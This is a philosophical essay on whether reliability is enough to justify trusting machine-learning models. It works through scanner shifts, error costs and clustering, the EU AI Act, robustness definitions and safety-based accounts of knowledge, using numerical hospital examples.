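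Humphreys suggested setting a limit on strangeness. Scientists would agree on a way to measure how far an output is from the truth, and would call a model reliable only if no input could produce an output farther away than some threshold, δ. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite number of tests can show that such an input does not exist. Even to be 95% confident that strange errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000, a developer would have to test about 30,000 random cases without finding any. They also object that the limit could rule out an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one whose errors are more familiar. In the oncology example, a hospital might have to choose a model that makes 50 familiar errors per 1,000 cases over one that makes ten errors, some of them strange. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do.

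### How much each error costs

Suppose model D is wrong in 2% of cases and each error costs 1 unit, perhaps the price of an unnecessary appointment. Its average loss is 0.02 per case. Model E is wrong in only 1% of cases, but a tenth of its errors cost 1,000 units each, and the rest cost 1. Its average loss is:

0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.009

Model E is more reliable than model D, but its average loss is about 50 times as high. Model E would be the better choice only if each of its grave errors caused a loss of less than 11 units.

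An ordinary test may not reveal this. In 2,000 random cases, model E will make two grave errors on average, but there is about a 14% chance that it will make none.

The severity of some errors does not make model E's outputs less likely to be true. Schmidt and Blatt nevertheless hold that severity can affect whether people are justified in believing an output, and not only what they should do with it. They illustrate this with a standard example from epistemology. You remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you put off depositing a cheque until then. If a mistake would cost you only a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open. If a mistake would be disastrous, it seems that you do not know until you have checked, even though your evidence is the same.

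Philosophers disagree about whether practical stakes can affect knowledge in this way. If they can, Schmidt and Blatt argue, the success rate that counts as "reliable" has to rise with the moral stakes. They do not give a formula, but weighing the harm of an error against the burden of checking suggests one. Suppose a check always catches an error, and an undetected error is 50 times as bad as having to run the check. Skipping the check then makes sense only when the model is right more than 98% of the time. If an error is 5,000 times as bad, the model has to be right more than 99.98% of the time.

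This gives a reliabilist a better answer to the police example than searching for faulty indicators does. The reliabilist can ask whether the algorithm's 99.999% accuracy is high enough when an error could send an innocent person to prison. It might not be, but one mistake would not be enough to show that.

### When errors come together

Two models can have the same success rate and average loss per case but cause different amounts of disruption. Suppose two hospitals each use a model on 1,000 cases a day for 100 days. Each model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 cases, so both are 99% reliable. One model makes ten errors every day, while the other makes none for 99 days and gets every case wrong on the remaining day.

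If staff can find and correct up to 20 errors a day, the first hospital will correct them all, but the second will correct only 20 and leave 980 uncorrected. A test on one randomly chosen day would also be misleading at the second hospital, because the model would have a 99% chance of getting a perfect score.

One advantage of clustering is that people are more likely to notice a sudden wave of errors than ten errors a day, which might go unnoticed for months. If the second hospital's staff realize after 50 cases that something is wrong and switch the model off, they will have 50 errors to deal with instead of 1,000.

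Errors tend to cluster when they have a common cause, such as a faulty software update or a new scanner. A model that fails in this way is brittle, even if its average over the whole period is excellent. A common cause can also make a backup useless. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems that ran the same software, and *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, reports that they failed simultaneously. If two units each fail on 1% of flights for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one flight in 10,000, but if the same conditions always cause both to fail, both will fail on one flight in 100.

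### Moral claims

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that an opaque model can justify a belief if it is reliable. But they argue that a decision with serious consequences for a person also needs moral justification, which requires that the person can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it. A prisoner who gets a high score from COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending, cannot present extenuating circumstances to it. This objection applies regardless of how many errors an algorithm makes, how serious they are or when they occur.

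Higher accuracy does not remove this claim to a hearing. Suppose a model labels 10,000 prisoners as likely to reoffend and is right about 7,000 of them. If its developers improve it until it is right about 9,900, the number of false labels falls from 3,000 to 100. That is a great improvement, but each of the 10,000 prisoners still has as strong a claim to a hearing as before, because nobody can tell in advance which 100 have false labels.

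Smart and colleagues recommend human procedures for challenging such a model's outputs and for holding people responsible. A reliabilist about belief can agree. These procedures would still be necessary if the model were more robust, since a prisoner can have good grounds for an appeal even when the model works equally well in every prison.

Strange errors make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that it would be unfair to blame engineers for failing to foresee a particular strange error, although engineers may deserve blame for careless testing or for concealing the general risk. They therefore recommend ways to compensate victims without having to find someone at fault.

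Users have responsibilities too. Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism should assess the whole process that leads to a person's belief, including how she interprets the output. They discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation but can detect it only from solid objects, so it may miss other contamination in a laboratory. Suppose its map is right in 900 of 1,000 rooms and the other 100 are all laboratories. A police officer who accepts every map will be right 90% of the time. An officer who knows not to rely on the map in laboratories will be right every time she relies on it. Members of the public are much safer with the second officer, even though both use the same robot.

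### Accuracy and robustness in EU law

The European Union's AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate requirements. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the text of the law, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developers measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its environment. Protection against adversarial examples comes under cybersecurity.

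A high test score is therefore not enough to satisfy the article. But the article sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness, and *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The article suggests backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but a backup that runs the same software gives little protection against a software fault, as Ariane 5 showed.

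These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III includes biometrics and law enforcement, that Annex I covers medical devices, and that the new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

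A new face-identification system for the police would normally fall under the 2027 date, and a new model for diagnosing pneumonia under the 2028 date. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Developers and users of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

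## Is robustness just reliability over a wider range of cases? The accounts of 2022 and 2023

The AI Act lists accuracy and robustness as separate requirements, but they may differ only in scope. Model B diagnosed 95% of images correctly when 5% of them came from scanner Y, but it would diagnose only 54.5% correctly if half came from that scanner. On a deflationary view, we don't need a separate concept of robustness to describe this, because calling Model B "brittle" just means that it is reliable over a narrow range of cases and unreliable over a wider one.

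I will call this view reductionism, for lack of a standard name. If it is correct, brittle models do not threaten reliabilism. A reliabilist can count more cases, find that the model gets too many of them wrong, and stop trusting it without adding any condition to her theory. To test reductionism, we need a definition of robustness precise enough to compare with a success rate.

### A definition with four parts

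Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which might change. The target is robust to the modifier if no change to the modifier within a stated domain moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. In symbols:

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, α the tolerance, and d the distance between two values of the target.

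The expression do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, rather than just observing that it is m. If staff use scanner Y mostly on crowded nights, when they are rushed and the images come out blurred, accuracy will be lower in weeks with many Y images even if the scanner itself makes no difference. The definition concerns what would happen if the hospital moved patients from one scanner to the other and changed nothing else, whether or not it ever does so.

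In the hospital example, the target is a model's success rate, and the modifier m is scanner X's share of the images, which starts at 0.95. Model B's success rate is 9.5 + 90m percent, so its distance from the starting value is 90 × |m − 0.95| percentage points. With a tolerance of two points, model B is robust as long as X's share stays between about 92.8% and 97.2%. At the even mix, the distance is 40.5 points.

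If the hospital gets rid of scanner Y, model B's success rate rises by 4.5 points to 99.5%. The formula counts this change as a failure, even though it is an improvement. A hospital would presumably count only drops. The formula is easy to adjust for this, but a measure that ignores improvements is no longer a distance in the mathematical sense.

Model A's distance is zero for every mix. Freiesleben and Grote consider this kind of robustness trivial, because a modifier that never affects the target is not a cause of it. The interesting cases are those in which the modifier affects the target, but only slightly within the domain. Model A also loses its perfect result if the target is each patient's diagnosis instead of the success rate, since some patients could get conflicting diagnoses from the two scanners.

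Freiesleben and Grote see little sense in a domain that includes every possible change. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which they take to show that every model's performance drops on some distributions. Requiring robustness to every change would therefore mean rejecting every model.

### Cases that depend on the model

"A wider range of cases" suggests a fixed set of cases, only some of which the developers have seen so far. That fits two of the kinds of failure that Freiesleben and Grote discuss.

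In a natural distribution shift, the pattern of cases changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new camera, different lighting or a change in the patient population. A shortcut can cause errors even without a shift. In one of their examples, most of the COVID-19 patients in the training data are women, so the model learns to treat the shape of the pelvis as a sign of the disease. This sample misrepresented the hospital's patients from the start, even if those patients never change. Testing the model on cases from the whole population would expose the error.

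Adversarial examples are harder to treat as a matter of reliability over a wider range of cases, because an attacker does not choose cases at random. A model might report cancer for exactly one of a million slight alterations to a photograph of a harmless mole. It would be right 99.9999% of the time on alterations chosen at random, but wrong every time against an attacker who can find the exception. Freiesleben and Grote note that attackers can find such alterations without seeing inside the model, because alterations that fool one model often fool others. Defences tend to work only against certain attacks, and they may lower the model's accuracy on ordinary cases.

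The model can also cause a shift itself. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model to help decide whom to treat first. Some patients who are at high risk or distrust algorithms go elsewhere, so the model then serves a different population from the one it learned from. Loan applicants may also make small transactions just to raise their credit scores. If a credit model is right about 90% of ordinary applicants but only 50% of those who game it, and 30% of applicants learn to game it, its success rate falls to 78%. Retraining helps until people adapt to the new model. This process can reach a stable point, where people stop adapting and performance stays high, but only under very demanding conditions.

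A reductionist therefore cannot always fix a range of cases first and then compare models over it, since replacing the model may change the cases. She can still say that each model should be judged by its success rate on the cases it would attract. But estimating that rate requires predicting how people will respond to the model, which a larger sample of past cases will not show.

### Generalization and extrapolation

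Freiesleben and Grote also ask whether an established concept already covers robustness. Generalization usually means doing well on new cases from the same distribution, and model B does that. A reductionist needs the broader idea of out-of-distribution generalization, which means doing well on cases from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Grote object that this idea doesn't specify which distribution is meant or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. But that only shows the definition is incomplete, and a reductionist can complete it by borrowing their domain and tolerance.

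Their better argument is that robustness applies to more than success. Some programs that explain a model's outputs give a very different explanation after a tiny change to the image, even if the diagnosis stays the same and is correct. Robustness can also be a defect, whereas being right more often is not. Researchers found that some saliency maps were robust to the specifics of the model they were meant to explain, which is a reason to doubt that they describe it at all.

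Extrapolation means predicting beyond the range the data cover. A model that has learned to estimate lung capacity from patients aged 20 to 80 interpolates for a 50-year-old and extrapolates for a 95-year-old. According to Freiesleben and Grote, extrapolation is at most one kind of robustness, because extrapolation presupposes that the link between inputs and right answers stays the same, and robustness does not presuppose this.

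In the earlier example of COVID-19 symptoms, suppose that 60% of people with a certain set of symptoms had the disease in 2020, but only 20% in 2022. A model that always outputs "COVID-19" for those symptoms would be right 60% of the time in 2020 and 20% of the time in 2022, on identical inputs. A reductionist's "wider range of cases" must therefore include different circumstances as well as different inputs. She can accept that, but still has to say which circumstances and inputs count.

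### The generality problem

Reliabilists had met this difficulty long before anyone applied their theory to machine learning. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who sees a maple tree through a window. The particular chain of events that produces her belief that a maple is there happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types, such as seeing and classifying a tree by its leaves. Because Smith is looking through a pane of glass, it also belongs to a type that sounds hopeless, identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction.

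A process reliabilist has to say which type of process must be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified. Conee and Feldman require a principled answer, not one chosen case by case to give the desired verdict. It must also fit plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and it must not bring in a rival theory under another name, for instance by calling the type "belief based on adequate evidence". They considered the prospects for such an answer "worse than bleak".

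They distinguish this from the further question of which situations to include when counting a type's successes, once the type has been chosen. Both questions matter for a doctor who reads a diagnosis from model B. "Believing model B" has a success rate of 95% on the old mix and 54.5% on the even one, while "believing model B about an image from scanner X" has a success rate of 99.5%.

Measuring reliability also requires choosing a time period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem and credits it to Matthew Frise, who observed that trusting the weather forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago. If the hospital has the old mix for six months and the even mix for the next six, with the same number of images in each period, model B's success rate is 95% for the first half, 54.5% for the second and about 75% for the year.

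### Counting only similar cases

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose 2023 proposal Grote and colleagues summarise, argued that reliability should be measured over a local range of cases. If every possible input counted, nearly every model would be unreliable. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, and most of them look like static. A model that always has to name an object will be wrong about almost all of them. Counting only realistic images doesn't solve the problem, as the overturned buses of Alcorn and colleagues showed. Yet it seems that a person can sometimes be justified in believing a good model that says a photograph contains a dog, and if so, the range has to be smaller.

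Buijsman limits the range of cases in two ways. The inputs must resemble the actual one and differ from it only in plausible ways. The cases must also concern the same sort of belief. If the model outputs "dog", the relevant cases are those where it outputs "dog" and those where "dog" would have been the right answer.

The restriction to one sort of belief can make a large difference. The earlier screening model was right about 94.9% of all patients. But for the belief that a patient is ill, the relevant cases are the 134 patients it labelled "ill" and the four ill patients it missed, and it was right about only 26% of these 138.

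Similarity needs a measure. One option is to add up the differences between two inputs, dividing each difference by the amount that feature typically varies. Two loan applicants might differ by five years in age, where ten is typical, and by €2,000 in income, where €8,000 is typical. The distance between them is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. (Any fixed limit on how far apart "similar" inputs can be causes problems of its own.)

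Buijsman gives the example of software that classifies people's gender from photographs. It was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group it served worst. If nine in ten photographs showed white men and the rest showed people from that group, its overall accuracy would be about 95.6%, which doesn't match its accuracy for either group. On Buijsman's view, a user could be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for another face.

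Model B's outputs divide in the same way if images from the two scanners look different enough. A diagnosis from scanner X is justified because the model is right about 99.5% of similar images, and it remains justified even if the hospital buys more Y scanners. Buijsman's range depends on which inputs resemble the actual one, not on which inputs the model is likely to receive. This suits a reductionist, who can describe the model's apparent brittleness as high reliability in one region and low reliability in another.

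It is less helpful to the doctor, because if her screen shows only "pneumonia", she cannot tell which region she is in. Her belief may be justified for one patient and unjustified for the next without her noticing any difference. Many reliabilists accept this, since they don't require people to know whether their beliefs are justified, but she still has no way to decide which outputs to trust.

### Why finer descriptions do not settle it

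Describing the process more precisely might seem to make a special range unnecessary. Instead of assessing the reliability of "believing model B" over images from scanner X, we could define the process as "believing model B about images from scanner X".

One difficulty is that philosophers have mostly tried to classify processes by what happens in the believer's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack Lyons identifies a process by its steps and the psychological variables that affect them. A doctor who accepts whatever appears on her screen goes through the same steps for both scanners, so her beliefs all come from one type of process. Other philosophers prefer ordinary descriptions, but these don't distinguish the scanners either, because most people would probably say that she formed her belief by reading it on the screen.

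James Beebe's proposal does separate the scanners, because it divides processes by any factor that is statistically relevant to reaching the truth. But it is hard to stop dividing. Model B is wrong about 95 of the 19,000 images from scanner X. If those 95 tend to be darker than the rest, darkness is relevant too, and so is whatever distinguishes the dark images it gets wrong from those it gets right. Eventually, the correct diagnoses and the mistakes fall into separate types. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that a belief would then count as reliably formed only if it was true. A false belief could never be justified, which is not what reliabilists want.

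Finer process types make sense when the user knows something relevant, such as where not to rely on the rescue robot that Schmidt and Blatt discuss. Similarly, a radiographer who ignores model B on scanner Y follows a different process from a colleague who accepts every result. That helps the radiographer, but the colleague's process remains coarse. Even the radiographer's success rate could change if the hospital bought a third kind of scanner, so someone still has to decide whether that possibility counts.

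### Counting across possible environments

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, widened the range, whereas Buijsman narrowed it. They hold that a justified belief comes from a process that would be reliable across a wide range of possible environments, including many the believer will never visit. They had earlier called a similar property "robustness".

Henderson and Horgan illustrate the view with a new version of the barn façade example. In this district, all the yellow buildings are real barns, and the façades are other colours. Athena has long experience of barns and recognizes them by their general appearance, so the façades fool her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. If there are 20 yellow barns and 80 façades, Athena will call all 100 buildings barns and be right about 20, while Fortuna will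 call only the 20 yellow ones barns and be right about them all. Henderson and Horgan still hold that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's are not.

Fortuna is using a shortcut. Yellow goes with barns in this district, just as the mark in the corner goes with pneumonia on scanner X. Suppose that in nine other districts only 10% of yellow buildings are barns, and that Athena is right 99% of the time there. If all ten districts count equally, Athena's average success rate is about 91% and Fortuna's is 19%.

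Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, add that a good process responds to information about risks. Through experience, a normal perceiver becomes automatically sensitive to signs of the risks she has met. Model B lacks this sensitivity, since it treats the mark as a sign of illness whichever scanner the image comes from.

The proposal sets a high standard for ordinary perception. Some young birds recognize a parent by a red spot on its beak. Painted cardboard could fool them, and many possible environments are full of it, but in a real nest the method works, and not by accident. A critic can say that Fortuna's problem is luck, because she happened to see a yellow barn first and happens to be in the one district where that rule works. If so, justification requires a process that is reliable for a good reason in the believer's actual environment, but the process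 doesn't have to succeed in distant ones.

Buijsman accepts much of this criticism. He also requires reliability to be non-accidental, and suggests that a model's training can make it so for inputs like those in its training data. This deals with Fortuna, but the implication for model B is less clear. Model B's success on images from scanner X is no accident in the sense that training fitted it to such images, but it is accidental in the sense that the mark has nothing to do with pneumonia. Buijsman leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability for later work, so his view does not settle whether a model that uses a dependable shortcut can justify anyone's beliefs.

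There are also infinitely many possible environments, so there is no obvious way to count them, and "most of them" has no plain numerical meaning. My example gave a clear result only because I chose ten districts and weighted them equally. A reductionist who wants to count over a wide range of environments needs weights, and the natural weights are probabilities.

### Averages and worst cases

Finally, Freiesleben and Grote compare robustness with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how uncertain a result is, given everything that might vary. Uncertainty quantification weights each possibility by its probability, whereas robustness treats every possibility in the domain equally, so a single bad one is enough to rule robustness out.

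The hospital example shows how much these can differ. If there is a 1% chance that the mix of scanners will become even, model B's expected reliability is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 54.5%, or about 94.6%. The table gives its expected reliability for other probabilities.

| Chance of an even mix | Model A, expected | Model B, expected | Model B if the shift comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 94.6% | 54.5% |
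| 10% | 95% | 91% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 54.5% |

In the first row, the two models look almost identical. Over 20,000 images, model B makes 1,081 errors on average, only 81 more than model A. But a hospital using model B would see either 1,000 errors, if the mix stayed the same, or 9,100, if it changed. A model that was right 94.6% of the time on every mix would have the same expected reliability as model B, without the danger of a jump to 9,100 errors when the mix changes.

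For a single patient, the average may be all that matters. Before anyone knows whether the shift will happen, model B and the steady model each have about a 94.6% chance of getting a future diagnosis right. The reductionist's case is strongest here. The hospital is in a different position because a shift would affect all its patients together.

Judging models only by their worst case can also mislead. If the domain includes every mix from all X to all Y, model B's worst success rate is 9.5% and model C's is 40%, so C ranks above B even though C is usually wrong and B has been right 95% of the time. The result also depends on which cases the domain includes. If the hospital leaves out the even mix, it will miss model B's danger, and if it includes a day when every scanner produces static, no model will pass.

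Probability also enters through the choice of domain, which, according to Grote and colleagues' summary, depends on what one can reasonably expect in the context. Likelihood therefore determines whether a possibility is included in the domain, but plays no further role in robustness. This resembles the safety condition on knowledge, which Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, describes as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". A close possibility of error makes a belief unsafe even if it is improbable.

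*Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, distinguishes two assumptions about a model. The assumption of reliability is that the model will work in settings close to those of its training and test data, while the assumption of robustness is that it will work in every setting where it might be useful. Spelda and Stritecky argue that when settings are unstable or inaccessible, nobody can justify either assumption, or estimate how likely a shift is, without circular reasoning. The estimate relies on past settings being a guide to future ones, and that is what's in doubt.

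This seems too strong for the hospital, which can ask its own purchasing department about the scanners. It is more persuasive for a mutating virus or an inventive attacker. Spelda and Stritecky recommend giving up the claim to reliability in such cases and settling for a strategy that is optimal among those available. The one they adopt, from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those with more past successes. With m methods and n rounds of prediction, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most:

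1.78 × √(ln m / n)

For three methods, that is about 19 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.9 after 10,000. The guarantee needs no probabilities and holds however the environment changes, provided the score meets certain mathematical conditions. But it only compares the strategy with the methods the strategy combines, so if all of them fail after a shift, the strategy can fail too.

### What the reductionist can still say

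A reductionist can report a model's reliability separately for each environment instead of defending the average. For model B, the formula 9.5 + 90p gives the success rate for every mix of scanners. From it, anyone can calculate the average for any set of probabilities, the worst case over any domain, and whether the model passes Freiesleben and Grote's test for any tolerance. As far as success rates are concerned, robustness is then nothing more than reliability. The rates must be the ones the model would have if someone changed the mix, but a reliabilist like Durán, who treats reliability as a propensity, already takes such hypothetical rates into account.

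I think this reply is right about success rates, but it requires a reliabilist to provide more than a single figure. Ferrario and colleagues call a process reliable if it usually gives adequate results "across the kinds of cases in which it is used". Model B meets that description under the old mix, but we cannot infer from that what it would do under another. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) comes closer to a full profile, since it treats the boundaries of a system's reliability as a separate dimension from its performance.

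Another way to reduce robustness to reliability is to redefine reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety engineering and treats robustness as one of several dimensions of reliability, alongside predictability (whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail). Under this definition, a brittle model is unreliable by definition. The wording is harmless, but engineers who adopt it still have to measure robustness separately from the share of true outputs.

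Even a complete list of success rates omits some kinds of instability. Model A could be right 95% of the time on each scanner and give conflicting diagnoses to 10% of patients, or to none. A reductionist can capture this difference by recording whether each patient's diagnosis is correct on each scanner, because when two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right. This method can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If a model diagnoses the same brain tumour as meningitis on one scanner and as a stroke on the other, it is wrong both times, so the record shows no change even though the patient's treatment would depend on which scanner was used.

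## The argument that trust requires knowledge, 2023 to 2025

A hospital with a full list of model B's success rates would know where the model fails, but a doctor reading a single diagnosis would still have to decide whether to accept it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that the doctor should accept it only if she is in a position to know that it is true. A model that is usually right may not put her in that position.

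### From trust to knowledge

Vandenburgh's argument has four premises:

1. Trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry.
2. A person should believe something in this way only if she is in a position to know it.
3. She knows it only if her belief is safe, so that it could not easily have been false.
4. A reliable model can lead her to a true belief that could easily have been false.

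If all four are right, reliability is not enough for trust.

The argument applies only to cases that meet its definition of trust. A radiologist who examines the image herself, for example, does not need to know that the model's output is true.

A reliabilist is most likely to reject the claim that belief requires knowledge. Vandenburgh supports this claim with the Blue Bus case, in which a company owns 80% of the buses. That share would not entitle a court to stop looking for witnesses or to punish the company, and a common explanation is that the court does not know whose bus it was. He adds that nobody should trust a person who says what they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%.

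The second example is weak, because 90% is a poor record for someone reporting facts. If the man invented only one statement in 10,000, most people would probably take his word about the time of a train. The Blue Bus case is harder for a reliabilist to explain, since a court would still want a witness even if the company ran 99% of the buses. But a court can punish people, so its rules may reflect fairness to defendants as well as what it takes to believe something.

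In 2008, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defended a similar rule for action, that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, borrows the rule but replaces "know" with "justifiably believe". With that change, Vandenburgh's conclusion no longer follows, because someone with a justified belief from a reliable model could act on it even if she was lucky that it was true.

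Vandenburgh points out that a model can owe its accuracy to a shortcut or to the rarity of a disease, as the model that always answers "healthy" does. He thinks this makes it more like the Blue Bus investigator, who guessed from bus statistics, than the woman with the stopped clock. She used a good method and was unlucky that her clock had stopped, whereas the method of a model that uses a shortcut itself depends on luck.

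*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that choose the right action but explain it incorrectly, and concludes that people should not rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. But a faulty explanation doesn't prove that a success was lucky, since many people can catch a ball and still explain badly how they did it.

### Which cases are nearby?

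A model's output is safe if it is true in every similar situation in which the model would give the same output. Philosophers often picture similarity as a distance between possible worlds, and count a world as near the actual one if that distance is below some limit. Digital images consist of numbers, so the average difference between their pixels is an obvious candidate for the distance.

Vandenburgh rejects pixel distance because it can put similar situations far apart. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, little else in the world would have been different, but the pixels would no longer line up. An extreme example is a picture of alternating black (0) and white (1) vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and vice versa, so the average difference is 1, the largest possible. A blank rectangle of mid-grey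 (0.5) differs from the original by only 0.5, so it counts as more similar to the stripes than the shifted stripes do.

Pixel distance can also make very different situations look identical. Suppose a hacker breaks into the hospital's records and makes a healthy patient's X-ray identical to a COVID-19 patient's. The distance between the two images is zero, but a great deal would have to change to turn an ordinary case of COVID-19 into a healthy patient with a forged X-ray.

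Vandenburgh concludes that a technical measure of distance cannot simply replace the philosophical one. He relies instead on judgments about examples, which any future measure would have to match.

### COVID-19 or SARS?

In one example, a model distinguishes patients with COVID-19 from healthy people very well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 with COVID-19 and 60 with SARS, and the model is right about everyone without SARS. The table compares this hospital with another that has only one SARS patient.

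| Measure | 60 SARS patients | One SARS patient |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom the model diagnoses correctly | 94% (940 of 1,000) | 99.9% (999 of 1,000) |
| "COVID-19" outputs that are true | 62.5% (100 of 160) | 99% (100 of 101) |
| "No COVID-19" outputs that are true | 100% (840 of 840) | 100% (899 of 899) |

Vandenburgh considers every "COVID-19" output unsafe in a hospital where SARS is common, including the 100 that are true. He treats the actual patient as a random draw from the local population and counts a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the "COVID-19" output, is above a certain threshold. The probability of SARS given that output is 37.5% in the first hospital and about 1% in the second.

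In his work on causal safety, Vandenburgh expresses a similar idea with an equation, using the example of something that looks like a sheep. Adapted to the X-rays, it is:

A = (C and not H) or U

The signs of COVID-19 appear in the lungs (A) if the patient has the disease (C) and nothing hides its signs (H), or if something else, such as SARS, causes them (U). A doctor can ignore U if it is improbable given the signs and has not actually happened. With 60 SARS patients in the hospital, U is too probable to ignore.

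A reliabilist can reach the same verdict without mentioning knowledge. Palermos and Buijsman both gave reasons to count success separately for each kind of output, and 62.5% is a poor success rate for the output "COVID-19". The example shows that overall accuracy is a bad guide to how reliable a particular output is, but it doesn't show that trust requires more than reliability.

The two views can disagree when errors are rarer. With five SARS patients, 100 of the 105 "COVID-19" outputs (about 95%) are true, which many reliabilists would call reliable. If a possibility counts as nearby when its probability is above 1%, the outputs are unsafe, but if the threshold is 5%, they are safe. For a model that makes only one kind of error, safety in this sense just requires a higher success rate.

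Safety can set a lower standard when a model makes many kinds of error. Suppose 20 different diseases resemble COVID-19, and each accounts for nine of every 1,000 "COVID-19" outputs. Each possibility has a probability of 0.9%, below the 1% limit, so none is nearby and the outputs would be safe, although 18% of them are false. Vandenburgh accepts a similar result for causal safety. If 50 guests say they will come to a party and each has a 10% chance of not turning up, the belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe, although it has only about a 0.5% chance of being true. He can still refuse to trust the model that confuses 20 diseases, because he also requires a trustworthy model to be reliable. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, since "some other disease", counted as one possibility, has a probability of 18%, which is above the limit.

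The word "local" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose all 60 SARS patients are in the hospital's east wing, along with 20 of the patients with COVID-19. In the west wing, all 80 "COVID-19" outputs are true. They are safe if the local population is the west wing, but not if it is the whole hospital.

### Irrelevant features, harmful and harmless

Vandenburgh also finds nearby cases by changing the thing the model should detect and leaving the background alone. For example, a model might label every bird on water a gull. It would label a real gull correctly, but it would have given the same label to a warbler, a small songbird, in the same place. Vandenburgh therefore calls the original output unsafe.

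This can conflict with counting only probable cases as nearby. Suppose a reserve has 500 gulls, all on water, and 500 warblers, five of them on water. The model labels 505 birds as gulls and is right about 500 of them, or 99%, the same success rate as for "COVID-19" in the hospital with one SARS patient. If a SARS patient is a remote possibility in that hospital, a warbler on water should be equally remote in the reserve.

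Vandenburgh's causal account offers a way to distinguish the two cases. The hospital's model responds to lung changes that COVID-19 causes. SARS is a rare cause of the same changes, so the doctor can ignore it. But on this account, the rarity of an error is an excuse only if the evidence is causally connected to the fact, and a gull does not cause the water beneath it. The boundary is still unclear. Vandenburgh notes that animals and backgrounds are not really independent, since the setting influences which animals turn up.

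A causal connection also does not guarantee that a model is useful. A collapsed lung leads to treatment with a chest tube, so a doctor might know of the collapse from a model that detects only the tube. But the model's "no collapse" outputs would be unsafe for untreated patients, who have no tube to detect.

Relying on an irrelevant feature can also be harmless. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. The model also receives an irrelevant input y, calculates z = x + 0.3xy, and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5. The table compares it with a second model, added here for contrast, that calculates x + 0.6y and uses the same cut-off.

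| x (right answer) | y (irrelevant) | x + 0.3xy | Output | x + 0.6y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

When x and y are both 1, a program that explains individual outputs could reasonably highlight y for either model, because y raises the total in both. But y never changes the output of Vandenburgh's model, which is always right. The other model can output 1 because of y alone, so its correct answer in the last row is unsafe if x could easily have been 0.

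A heat map that highlights a patient's shoulders is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the model is faulty. To find out whether the feature does harm, researchers have to change it and see whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with edited X-rays.

### Does trust require resistance to attack?

A model is adversarially robust if small or invisible changes to its inputs cannot fool it. Vandenburgh argues that trust does not require this, because people are not adversarially robust either. A convincing liar can fool a careful listener, and a zoo could fool its visitors by painting mules to look like zebras. Visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at a zebra, because painted mules are a remote possibility there. Trust in a model likewise depends on whether attacks are likely where people use it.

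Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs of skin as showing cancer, and it is right about every unaltered one. If a clinic takes and stores the photographs itself, none may be altered. If an insurer pays claims based on uploaded photographs, 100 may be altered images of healthy skin, so only 90% of the model's "cancer" labels are correct. The model is equally easy to fool in both places, but only the insurer has a reason to distrust it.

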